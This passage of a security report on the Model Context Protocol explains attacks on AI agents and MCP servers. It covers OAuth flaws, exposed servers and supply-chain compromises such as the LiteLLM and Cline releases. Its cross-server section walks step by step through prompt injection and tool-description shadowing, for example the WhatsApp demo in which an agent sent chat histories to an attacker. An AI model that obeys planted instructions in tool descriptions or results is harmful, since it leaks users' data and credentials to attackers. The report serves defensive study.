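The server can recognise such a request by its `Origin` header, in which the browser names the site the page came from, and that name is still the attacker's. The June 2025 specification already required servers to check this header (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the November version clarified that they must answer an invalid one with an error (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Browsers omit the header from some simple requests, so a careful server also checks which host name the request was addressed to.

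The MCP specification also recommends that local servers listen only on localhost. This keeps out other computers on the network, but it doesn't stop DNS rebinding, because the request comes from the user's browser.

### The MCP Inspector case

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers, lacked these protections until 2025. It consists of a web interface and a proxy, a background program that can start local servers. The proxy accepted requests without authentication, and a request could specify any command to run. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) showed that an attacker could take over a developer's machine if the developer simply visited a malicious web page while the tool was running.

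Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo Security, described two ways to do this. One was DNS rebinding, which Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* also explains. The other used a long-standing browser flaw that let public web pages send requests to 0.0.0.0, an address that can lead to the user's own machine. The page didn't need to read the reply, because the proxy ran the command as soon as the request arrived.

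Lumelsky warned that anyone who could reach the proxy over a local network could also exploit it without a browser, and he found copies of the tool exposed to the internet.

Oligo reported the problem on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. The vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), dates from 13 June and gives a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Lumelsky demonstrated the attack but reported no real victims.

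Version 0.14.1 added an `Origin` check and a secret token for each session. The check stops hostile web pages, because a script can't change the `Origin` header that the browser attaches. A program on another machine can send any header, so the token is needed to keep out attackers on the local network.

### Attacks on authorisation

A server that requires credentials may still give access to the wrong person. The first version of MCP, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The version of 26 March 2025 added a framework based on the login standard OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under OAuth, the client sends the user to an authorisation server to log in and give consent. That server sends a one-time code to the client's return address, which the client exchanges for an access token.

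Later versions added rules against three attacks on this process:

| Attack | What goes wrong | Rule | In the specification since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth proxy attack | Consent given to one client lets an attacker's client obtain a code | Ask the user to approve each client separately | 18 June 2025 |
| Token passthrough | A server accepts or forwards a token meant for another service | Bind each token to one server | 18 June 2025 |
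| Authorisation-server mix-up | The client sends a code to the wrong authorisation server | Check which server issued the reply | 28 July 2026 |

### An old consent cookie

The OAuth proxy attack affects servers that connect users to another company's service. Suppose the translation company's server can also save documents to a customer's cloud drive. It uses the same client ID at the drive's login page for all its customers, and it lets new clients register automatically. Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes an attack that would work like this:

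1. An employee of the shop connects to the translation server and lets it use the shop's drive. The drive's login page stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember this consent.
2. The attacker registers a client with the translation server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The employee clicks it. The drive's login page recognises the cookie and the translation company's client ID, so it doesn't ask for consent again.
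5. The translation server sends a code to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can use the shop's drive through the translation server.

MCP clients must also use PKCE, which requires a client to prove that it started a login before it can redeem the authorization code. PKCE stops an attacker who only intercepts a code, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker's own client started the login.

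Model Context Protocol described this kind of three-party login in March 2025 but did not require separate consent for each client. Model Context Protocol (2025) added that requirement in June. Under the current guidance, the translation server must show its own consent page before it sends the employee to the drive's login. The page must name the client, list the permissions it requests and show where the code will go. The employee may then notice an unfamiliar client, although some people will approve it anyway.

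Zhou's team found that many servers allowed a simpler attack that didn't need an old cookie. Of the 119 servers, 114 let anyone register a client with any return address, and 72 did not show that address on the consent page. An attacker could therefore send a victim to a genuine consent page and hope they clicked. The team obtained a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-26390, for a server of this kind that gives coding tools access to error reports.

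These rates don't apply to every server that uses OAuth, because the researchers tested only servers with automatic registration. They couldn't register by hand at each of the others. The July 2026 specification deprecates automatic registration in favour of a document that the client publishes at its own web address. Servers can keep the old method for compatibility, and those that do must still ask for consent to each client.

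### Tokens meant for another service

Token passthrough begins when a server accepts a token without checking which service it was issued for. Suppose the shop also uses a marketing firm's MCP server, and both the marketing firm and the translation company use the same authorisation server. The marketing firm receives the shop's token with each request. If the translation server accepts any valid token from that authorisation server, a dishonest employee of the marketing firm can send it the shop's token and fetch the shop's documents.

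The current rules require the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and require that server to reject tokens issued for any other server. Model Context Protocol (2025) states that the first requirement is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. This protection also depends on the authorisation server, because the token won't show where it is valid if the authorisation server ignores the name the client sends.

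The specification's ban on forwarding tokens addresses related risks. If the translation server forwarded the shop's token to the cloud drive, the drive's logs might not show which program had made the request. Someone with a stolen token could also use the translation server as a relay.

### A code sent to the wrong server

A mix-up attack requires a client that deals with more than one authorisation server, which is common in MCP because each tool server can name its own. Suppose the shop has connected to a malicious server whose operator also runs an authorisation server:

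1. The shop's host begins a login at the attacker's authorisation server.
2. The attacker redirects the employee's browser to the translation company's genuine login page, with the shop's client ID.
3. The employee logs in, and the genuine authorisation server returns a code to the host.
4. The host has recorded this as a login at the attacker's server, so it sends the code there.
5. The attacker redeems the code at the genuine server and gains access to the shop's translation account.

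PKCE may not help here, because the host sends its proof together with the code.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the rule that the July specification adopted. An authorisation server should include its own identity, called the issuer, in its reply. Before the login starts, the client records which issuer it expects, and it must stop if the reply contains a different one. Lauber considered giving each authorisation server its own return address instead, but a client can't list an address for every possible server in a document it publishes in advance.

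This change closes the hole only if the genuine authorisation server sends its issuer, although the release announcement describes the hole as closed. Clients must check any issuer they receive, but authorisation servers are only advised to send one. If a reply contains no issuer, the client checks whether the server it expected had advertised that it would include one. In a mix-up, the expected server is the attacker's, which can leave this out. The client then proceeds, under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's authorisation chapter. The maintainers expect to make the issuer mandatory in a future version.

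### How many servers are open to anyone

An attacker doesn't need any of these techniques if a server accepts requests without a credential. Zhou and colleagues searched two databases of internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used a fixed token or key, and about 30% used OAuth.

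Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was an internal customer-management system exposed by mistake. Anyone could query its more than 5,000 records, which included names, phone numbers, and email and postal addresses. Anyone could also query the shop's ticket server if someone moved it to a public address without adding a login.

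The scans also missed servers behind firewalls and some content-delivery networks, so the 40.55% applies to servers that are easy to find.

### The tests in *Exposed by Design*

In *Exposed by Design*, independent security researcher Padilla (2026) tested how exposed servers behaved. Padilla collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including public records of web certificates, software registries, MCP directories and internet scanners. A program then tried to start an MCP session at each address and counted a server as confirmed if it gave a valid reply.

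| Date in July 2026 | Possible addresses | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The four searches found 640 distinct servers, a small fraction of the roughly 21,000 public MCP addresses that the scanning company Censys had counted in May. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Only nine of the 41 with the most severe rating disappeared, so the dangerous servers were not all brief experiments.

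Padilla tested 414 of the 640 servers with 34 automated modules. Thirteen analysed tool descriptions and other published details, while 21 sent requests to the server. The tests covered nine categories of vulnerability and left out denial of service, which could have disrupted the servers. These were the main results:

| Finding | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak authentication, mainly no OAuth | 380 | 91.8% |
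| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Signs of tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Passes input unsafely to a command or database | 38 | 9.2% |
| Fetches internal addresses for a caller | 29 | 7.0% |
| Allows prompt injection through tool output | 22 | 5.3% |
| Reveals tokens or other secrets | 18 | 4.3% |

The 91.8% figure counts servers without OAuth, some of which require a fixed token or key instead. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the test program at the start, which raised the figure. The search of 21 July gives a better measure of open access. In that search, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential.

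The other counts come from automated tests whose error rates Padilla has not yet measured. Padilla checked the most convincing results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. If each came from a different server, about 16% of the tested servers had a confirmed vulnerability, but Padilla doesn't give that figure. Nineteen of the reports are public, and the other 49 were still confidential when Padilla wrote the paper.

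One public report describes a document-search server that passed a caller's text straight into a database query. A test query confirmed the flaw by returning far more data than a normal one, and the maintainer fixed it. In another case, a server that fetched web pages for its callers took 11.9 seconds to respond when given an address where cloud machines look up their own credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla inferred from the delay that the server could reach that address. The delay doesn't prove that an attacker would have received the credentials, and Padilla did not try to retrieve them.

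Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without requiring a login. This may be the most serious result, because such a tool could let a stranger take over the machine. But Padilla identified them by their names, such as "run_command", and their descriptions, and some may restrict which commands they accept.

### Servers that follow older rules

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found a lower rate of exposure in a scan of 14,353 servers in September 2026. The scan flagged nearly one in ten for settings that could expose them, such as listening on every network connection or turning authentication off, and correcting for false alarms reduced the share to 6.83%. The sample included servers with no remote address, whereas Zhou's team and Padilla looked only for servers that were online. The scan also detected no tool poisoning, another reason to treat Padilla's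 47 automated detections with caution.

The same scan found 308 servers that declared HTTP+SSE, an older way of sending messages over the web that MCP replaced in March 2025. Of these, 44.2% had at least one high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of servers that used its replacement. The older servers may receive less maintenance, so the old method isn't necessarily the cause of the problems.

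Older login methods are more common. In Zhou's study, 1,118 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth (46%) offered the automatic registration that MCP deprecated two months later. None of these studies counted servers by specification version, so the number that still follow older authorisation rules is unknown. Zhou's and Padilla's searches took place before the July revision and used the handshake that the revision removed, so they can't show how many servers have adopted the new issuer check.

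## Supply-chain compromisers

A supply-chain compromiser reaches an agent through something its operator installs or depends on, even though the server's author is honest. Suppose an attacker steals the password used to publish updates to the online shop's database package. The attacker can then publish a malicious update through the usual registry, under the usual name. The update arrives over an encrypted connection and can read the shop's database password as soon as it starts. The shop could install it even after thoroughly checking the package's authors.

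Once the hostile code runs, the attacker has the same powers as a malicious server operator. But a compromised package still has honest developers, who will want to remove the release as soon as they learn of it. The postmark-mcp package had no one in that role, because its own developer added the backdoor.

### Eight places to interfere

| Stage | What an attacker gains | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
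| Source repository | A change that reaches everyone who installs the next release | Whoever reviews changes to the code |
| Maintainer account | The right to approve changes or publish releases | The maintainer, on seeing a release they didn't make |
| Build system | Publishing credentials, and a way to alter a release without touching the public source code | Someone who compares the released package with the source |
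| Dependency | Code inside every project that uses it | The dependency's own maintainers |
| Package registry | A place to upload a lookalike, or a hostile version under a stolen account | The genuine author, or a security company that scans new uploads |
| Tool directory | A listing that sends users to the wrong package or address | The company whose name the listing uses |
| Hosting platform | Control of many authors' servers and of the keys that users send them | The platform's staff |
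| Client configuration file | Commands that the host runs at startup, and often keys in plain text | The machine's owner, if they open the file |

An attacker who changes the source repository can reach every user but has to get past anyone who reviews the code. Changing one configuration file affects only a single machine, but there may be no reviewer to get past.

The build system consists of the machines that test source code, package it and upload the package. It usually holds publishing credentials, and a reviewer who reads only the public source code will not see what an attacker adds there.

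Businesses have trouble monitoring an MCP server's dependencies because they didn't choose them. Many businesses pin the server, which means telling the host to install one exact version, but that version may still accept newer releases of the packages it uses. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned servers silently pulled in new dependencies when the security company Corelight tested them.

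Configuration files often leak without a break-in because developers accidentally publish them with their code. Darinor's *How to Vet an MCP Server Before You Install It* (2026) cites a search by the security company GitGuardian that found over 24,000 secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub. Of these secrets, 2,117 still worked.

### Three hostile releases in 2026

In 2026, attackers published hostile versions of two widely used AI developer tools, the coding agent Cline and the open-source gateway LiteLLM. LiteLLM connects programs to many companies' language models and to MCP tools. The figures below come from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the security company Integrity360, and two accounts by LiteLLM staff: Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) and Jensen and Wang's *The attack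 chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026).

| Release | Date | Time until someone noticed | Time available | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | 17 February | At most 8 hours | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | 69 minutes | About 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM | No figure in LiteLLM's account |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | Just under 80 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 40 minutes as container images | Unknown |

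The attacker used a stolen npm token to publish the Cline release. The release's only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. But Cline's users had not agreed to install an agent with full access to their machines, and the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

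According to the grith.ai blog, which LWN quotes, the attacker got the token by planting an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue. An AI agent that sorted the project's issues read the title and followed the instruction. An outsider who could only write text could then publish Cline's software. The headline's figure of 4,000 "developer machines" counts downloads, so fewer people may have been affected.

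### LiteLLM in March

The March attack on LiteLLM came through a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a tool that checks software for vulnerabilities, without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised version of Trivy read LiteLLM's permanent publishing credentials during a scan, because they were available to every step of the build. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, without adding malicious code to the main branch of LiteLLM's source.

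The research company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. FutureSearch noticed the attack only because a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until a machine crashed. By Integrity360's timeline, the report came 69 minutes after the first upload, which is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's statement that the packages were live for about 40 minutes.

The attackers also interfered with the public warning about the compromise. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. A user who checked the project's page would have found the report closed, so attackers can use a stolen maintainer account to delay detection as well as to publish software.

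### LiteLLM in October

LiteLLM tightened its build system after March, but the October attack began with a different mistake. Jensen and Wang describe these steps:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that system. The agents there proposed code changes through a GitHub token, which belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker took the token.
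3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran build jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to get approval for a change that would make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. When this failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. On 21 October, they requested a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

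LiteLLM's official system then built, signed and published the malware, so its signature was genuine. Approval normally required a device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish updates faster. Jensen and Wang note that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The release was discovered quickly, but by then the attacker had been able to access LiteLLM's GitHub for eleven days, and the key had been usable for more than four months. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) reports that ten days after the attack, nobody knew how many systems had installed the release.

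An attack on 11 May affected far more packages. According to LiteLLM, attackers published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official Python library of the AI company Mistral. The malware ran when a program loaded the library. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was not affected, because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the library. A business therefore needs a list of the packages on its machines, rather than the services it uses, to tell whether such an attack affects it.

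### Lookalike names

An attacker who can't break into an honest project can publish a lookalike under a similar name. Once someone installs the lookalike by mistake, the attacker becomes a malicious server operator.

Errico and colleagues use Slack to illustrate the problem. When they wrote in 2025, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI offered two unofficial packages, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. They point out that the command to install one looks official and doesn't reveal who wrote the package, though they don't accuse either package of being malicious. A user who suspected a fake had no genuine version to compare it with.

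Real attackers have used the same method. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro found two fake MCP servers on GitHub, advertised as a way for an AI agent to check the user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) explains that the servers installed a password stealer and a clipboard hijacker as soon as the host launched them, before the agent had called any tool.

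The people behind the two servers ran 36 repositories in all. The clipboard hijacker's wallets had received about $49,900 since February, but that total covers the whole operation, and it is unclear how much came through the MCP servers.

Skills, packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent, have the same weakness. *341 Malicious Skills, Zero Registry Checks* (Dumbris, 2026) describes an attacker who uploaded 341 malicious skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's official registry, between 27 and 29 January 2026. The skills had professional documentation and ordinary names such as "csv-data-parser", but contained programs that recorded keystrokes on Windows or stole data on macOS. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) covers the lookalike publisher names that had also appeared on ClawHub by June. A user who checks both the package and publisher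 names can still be fooled if both are imitations.

### What the official MCP registry verifies

The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025. It stores each server's name and installation instructions, but not its code, and points to a package on a registry such as npm or to the address of a remote server. Errico and colleagues warned that users might mistake a listing for approval, although a publisher only had to prove control of a GitHub repository or a domain.

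The rules were essentially the same in July 2026, when the registry was still a preview. The answers below follow Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* and the project's guidance for publishers:

| Question | Does the registry check? |
|---|---|
| Does the publisher control the GitHub account or domain in the server's name? | Yes |
| Does the package belong to the publisher who lists it? | Yes; a container image, for example, must carry a matching label |
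| Does the publisher represent the company whose service the server uses? | Only indirectly, if the server's name contains that company's domain or account |
| Does the code contain malware? | No, the registry leaves scanning to others |
| Has someone stolen the publisher's account? | No |

A listing under Slack's domain would therefore be good evidence that Slack published it, but one under an unknown person's GitHub account shows only that this person published it, whatever the description says. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* notes that lookalike names are still possible, since an attacker can prove control of an account whose name resembles a famous one.

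According to Fluid Attacks' May 2026 advisory, *Insecure functionality In github.com/modelcontextprotocol/registry*, the registry skipped the ownership check on container images when the site that stored them was refusing further requests. A publisher could then list somebody else's image as their own, but couldn't alter the image or use another person's name. The advisory rates the severity as low.

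Model Context Protocol (2025) announced at the MCP Registry's launch that anyone can report a malicious server and the maintainers can then remove it. But *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* (Model Context Protocol) says users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware but leave servers with security vulnerabilities in place. A removed server's details usually stay readable with the status "deleted", and each directory that copied the listing has to remove it separately.

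The registry relies on package registries and these directories to look for malicious code. But The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 indexed servers. Some listings led to expired domains, which an attacker might be able to buy and use to impersonate the old server.

Anthropic's directory has stricter rules. Remote servers that need authentication must use secure logins, and labels must show which tools can change or delete data. Local servers must use reasonably current versions of their dependencies. This reduces known vulnerabilities, but a developer who updates while a malicious release is available may install it.

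### The Smithery hosting flaw

Smithery lists MCP servers, and it also builds and hosts them from code their authors submit. In June 2025, GitGuardian found that one setting in the submitted build instructions could make Smithery's build machine include files from outside the author's own code. These files included a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran the servers.

Smithery's build system needed this credential only to store finished servers, but the credential also gave control over the machines that ran them. GitGuardian's researchers could list 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and run commands on them. They recorded the traffic to one server and found a customer's key for a search service in a request. An attacker could have done the same on the other servers and collected keys from thousands of customers.

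GitGuardian discovered the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. The flaw put 3,000 servers at risk, but GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used it.

The servers' developers had done nothing wrong, and inspecting their code would not have revealed the problem. During an attack, a customer would still have seen the usual address and a valid certificate. Smithery was best placed to notice an attack, for example by spotting unexpected commands on its machines.

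### Why one compromise reaches so many agents

An attacker who compromises a remote server exposes every agent connected to it at once, because they all send it requests and read its replies. A compromised package spreads more gradually, as machines install the update, though automatic updates speed this up. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are.

A compromised package can also reach unrelated programs and data on the same machine. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the October malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI developer tools and the keys to model providers stored in LiteLLM's database. If the shop's host used LiteLLM to reach its language model, the malware could have taken the database password from the same machine,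 even though the database package was clean.

Gateways make this worse because they hold many keys in one place. Trend Micro describes the March release as part of a campaign against developer tools, not AI in particular, that compromised a program that held many API keys and cloud credentials. Attackers may therefore not need to target agents to gain access to everything an agent can use.

### Why stolen tokens outlast the package

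Stolen credentials can keep working after the compromised package is removed from a registry. An access token stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, and many API keys never expire. LiteLLM's master key was public in May and still worked in October.

GitGuardian found that most servers connect to outside services with permanent keys instead of OAuth. OAuth can limit the damage, but GitGuardian acknowledges that it is no guarantee. In 2025, attackers broke into the sales-software company Salesloft, took the OAuth credentials it stored for its customers, and used them against hundreds of companies.

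An attacker can also use a stolen token to get others before anyone cancels it. After the October attack, LiteLLM decided to cancel every token for every system and supplier, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. A business that installed the October release faces a similar job, but it has to remove the malware's backdoor first, because new passwords typed on an infected machine could be stolen too.

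### How common malicious packages are

Several large studies have counted problems in published servers, but their figures measure different things:

| Figure | Out of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 96.89% | 64,611 servers collected, of which more than 37,288 could run | Servers that existing scanners call risky |
| 63% | 74,101 servers | Servers that another scanner puts in its lowest risk band |
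| 3.1% to 8.6% | More than 19,000 repositories | Estimated share with exploitable vulnerabilities |
| 341 skills | No total given | Malicious uploads to ClawHub over three days |

*Rethinking MCP Security* (July 2026) reports the first figure and concludes that the scanners' warnings were unreliable. The second comes from Schipper (2026), who runs the more lenient scanner and, in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, attributes the gap to differences in what each scanner claims. Neither percentage depends on a person confirming that a server is harmful.

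The third figure, from Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, is better supported because the team checked a sample by hand. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that its AI tools reported were exploitable. But these vulnerabilities are mistakes by honest developers, so the estimate doesn't measure how many servers are malicious. The ClawHub count does cover malicious packages, but it can't be converted to a rate without the total number of skills.

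The share of published servers that are malicious is unknown, and scanning more of them won't settle it. Suppose one server in a thousand is malicious. In the *MalTool* tests by Hu and colleagues, Cisco's scanner caught 30% of purely harmful tools and flagged 1% of honest collections. At those rates, a scan of 100,000 servers would flag about 30 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 honest ones, so 97% of its warnings would be false. Finding those 30 would require examining all 1,029 flagged servers by hand, and the scan would still have missed the other 70.

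Even a perfect census would miss most compromises of legitimate projects because they are so brief. The compromised October version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a scan on almost any other day of the year would have found no malicious code in the package.

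## Cross-server attackers

A cross-server attacker controls one of the servers connected to an agent and uses it to misuse another. The attacker may have written that server or tampered with a legitimate one. At the online shop, the translation company has no connection to the email server and no password for it, but it doesn't need them if it can get the agent to send an email.

The four servers' descriptions and results all enter the model's context, so hostile text from the translation server can lead the model to call the email tool. The email server then receives an ordinary call from its usual client, with no indication of which text prompted it. Data can also travel the other way, and the NSA warns that servers with no direct link may still receive each other's information through the client.

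### Shadowing

Shadowing is a form of tool poisoning in which an attacker writes a tool description that changes how the model uses another server's tool. For example, the translation company could write in its tool's description that every outgoing email must also go to an archive address. The model would have that sentence in its context whenever it wrote an email, even for customers who needed no translation.

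Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated a cross-server attack on the code editor Cursor. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious one that adds numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false technical reason for sending all email to one address. Cursor sent every message there, even when the user had specified a different recipient, and showed the change only in the arguments of the tool call.

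The agent never has to call the attacker's tool, so the record of its calls lists only the trusted email server. An investigator would probably suspect that server first.

The attacker has to know or guess that the agent has a tool worth redirecting. Invariant's tool description named its target, which is easy when the target is a public server, because anyone can look up its tool names. For a private server, referring to "any tool that sends email" might be enough, since a shop that answers customers almost certainly has one. The operator of a local server can read the host's configuration file, which lists the other servers. A remote operator could add a required field for the names of all available tools.

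### Tools with the same name

Suppose the translation company adds a second tool and calls it `send_email`, the same name the shop's email server uses for its tool. A host that identifies tools only by name might keep only the one it loaded last. Another host might give the model both tools to choose from. A host can prevent the clash by adding the server's name to each tool's name, but the NSA reports that clients often lack unique identifiers or strict rules for deciding which tool a name refers to.

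If the agent calls the impostor, the attacker learns the email's recipient and full text. The impostor can report success, and the genuine email server never receives the message. This attack is less useful against the customer-database server, because an impostor there would receive a name or an order number but would have to invent the record it returned.

Shen and colleagues note that earlier papers used "name collision" and "shadowing" inconsistently for similar ideas. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for agents, lists shadowing separately from tools with overlapping functions. The difference matters to an investigator because the genuine email server's log contains a message with the wrong recipient after shadowing, but no record of the message after a collision.

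An attacker needs a tool's exact name and a similar schema to replace it exactly, but a near match takes less knowledge. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, gives the example of a hostile tool called `git_clone_secure`, whose name suggests a safer way to copy a code repository. The attacker only has to know that developers copy repositories. When the model calls the tool, the tool returns instructions meant to override the agent's safety rules. Adding server names to tool names wouldn't prevent this, because the hostile tool's name already differs from the legitimate tool's.

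### Results that ask for a call elsewhere

A hostile server can also wait until the agent calls it, then include in its result a request that requires another server's tool. For example, the translation company might end a translated complaint with an invented sentence in which the customer asks for their order history to be sent to a new email address. Because the company reads each complaint before returning the translation, it can choose a complaint where the request sounds natural and translate the others honestly.

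Many earlier attacks of this kind, on products such as Zapier and ChatGPT, required the attacker to know which tools the agent could use and how to invoke them, according to *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. Invoking the tools is now easier because the model has every server's schema in its context, so the attacker can describe a goal in plain English and leave the model to work out the call. The attacker still has to guess what the agent can do. A request for something it can't do will fail, and the agent may mention the odd request to its user.

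### Chains of harmless tools

In some leaks, every call would look normal by itself. The translation company could write in its tool's schema that names and places translate better with the customer's record as background. The agent then looks up the record and sends it to the company along with a complaint to be translated. The agent already looks up records and sends complaints for translation many times a day, and it hasn't sent an email or contacted an unfamiliar address.

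The company supplies the untrusted text and receives the data, so it lacks only one of the three requirements for a leak, which is access to private data. It has to know that some other tool can provide the data, but it doesn't need the tool's name. Shen and colleagues point out that systems that monitor networks for data leaks often fail to inspect the contents of MCP messages.

They also describe chains that reveal a private fact by combining sources that each seem harmless. A customer might write a ticket asking the shop to hold a parcel until 14 August because the family is away. The database has the delivery address. Anyone who receives both knows which house is empty, but a filter that judged each result separately might let both through.

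### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, combined shadowing with a rug pull. Its authors, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, attacked an agent in these steps:

1. A user connects Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server, which can list chats and send messages, and to the attacker's server, which offers a fact of the day.
2. The user sees a harmless description of the fact tool and approves it.
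3. The second time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description. The host doesn't announce the change.
4. The new description tells the model that WhatsApp messages have to go through a "proxy" number, which belongs to the attacker. It also tells the model to include the results of any earlier chat listing, supposedly as proof of identity.
5. The agent lists the user's chats, and their contents enter the context.
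6. The user asks the agent to send someone a greeting. The model calls the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number, the greeting and the copied chats.
7. Cursor asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows a phone number and the word "Hi", while the copied chats are out of sight beyond its right-hand edge.
8. The user approves, and WhatsApp delivers the message to the attacker.

WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the attacker was the recipient. Sandboxing the attacker's server wouldn't have helped either, because the agent never called it and the server only supplied text.

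Invariant wrote that the attack could take a user's entire chat history "when in context". That condition limits the attack, because the model could copy only what an earlier listing had returned. Cursor did ask the user for approval, although the NSA's summary of the case describes the data as leaving without the user's notice or approval. The dialog hid what the user was approving. An attentive user could have stopped the attack if the host had displayed the whole message.

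Two days later, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer added an experiment without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts when it read the chats. The original wording had failed, so they disguised the new instructions as the end of a message record. They suspected that models give less weight to instructions in tool results than to those in tool descriptions. GPT-5's later results in MCP Security Bench fit that explanation.

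### How the risk grows with the number of servers

With four servers, each could attack any of the other three, giving 4 × 3 = 12 attacker-target pairs. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of servers. If each server independently has a 2% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one of *n* servers is hostile is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| Connected servers | Attacker–target pairs | Chance that at least one is hostile |
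|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 90 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 380 | 33.2% |

The 2% is purely illustrative, and it is surely too high for a server that the shop wrote itself.

The 7.8% figure also depends on the servers being independent, which is often a poor assumption because they may come from the same publisher or depend on the same package. In the extreme case, where one publisher wrote all four of the shop's servers, the chance that at least one is hostile would be only 2%, but if one were hostile, all four would be.

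Some pairs are also more dangerous than others. The database package's developers would gain little by steering the translation tool, and they may not need the model at all, since their code already runs on the host's machine. The translation company has much more to gain from the database and email servers, which its own code can't reach.

### Measured success rates

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of cross-server attacks. It tested 847 attack scenarios on agents connected to servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and to a hostile server the researchers controlled. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks that crossed from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time.

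In a separate test, they varied the number of servers and kept one of them under the attacker's control:

| Measure | 1 server | 2 servers | 3 servers | 5 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that spread to another server | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

The second server added 10.6 percentage points to the success rate and the third added 8.7. The next two together added 11.2.

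These rates are too old to describe current agents. The paper, from January 2026, analyses the first version of MCP, and newer models resist planted instructions much better than those three did. The upward trend may well hold for newer models, since each extra server gives an attacker more tools to target, but the paper's results can't confirm this.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, credits the same 78.3% result for five servers to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but links to another company's blog. The figure probably comes from Maloyan and Namiot.

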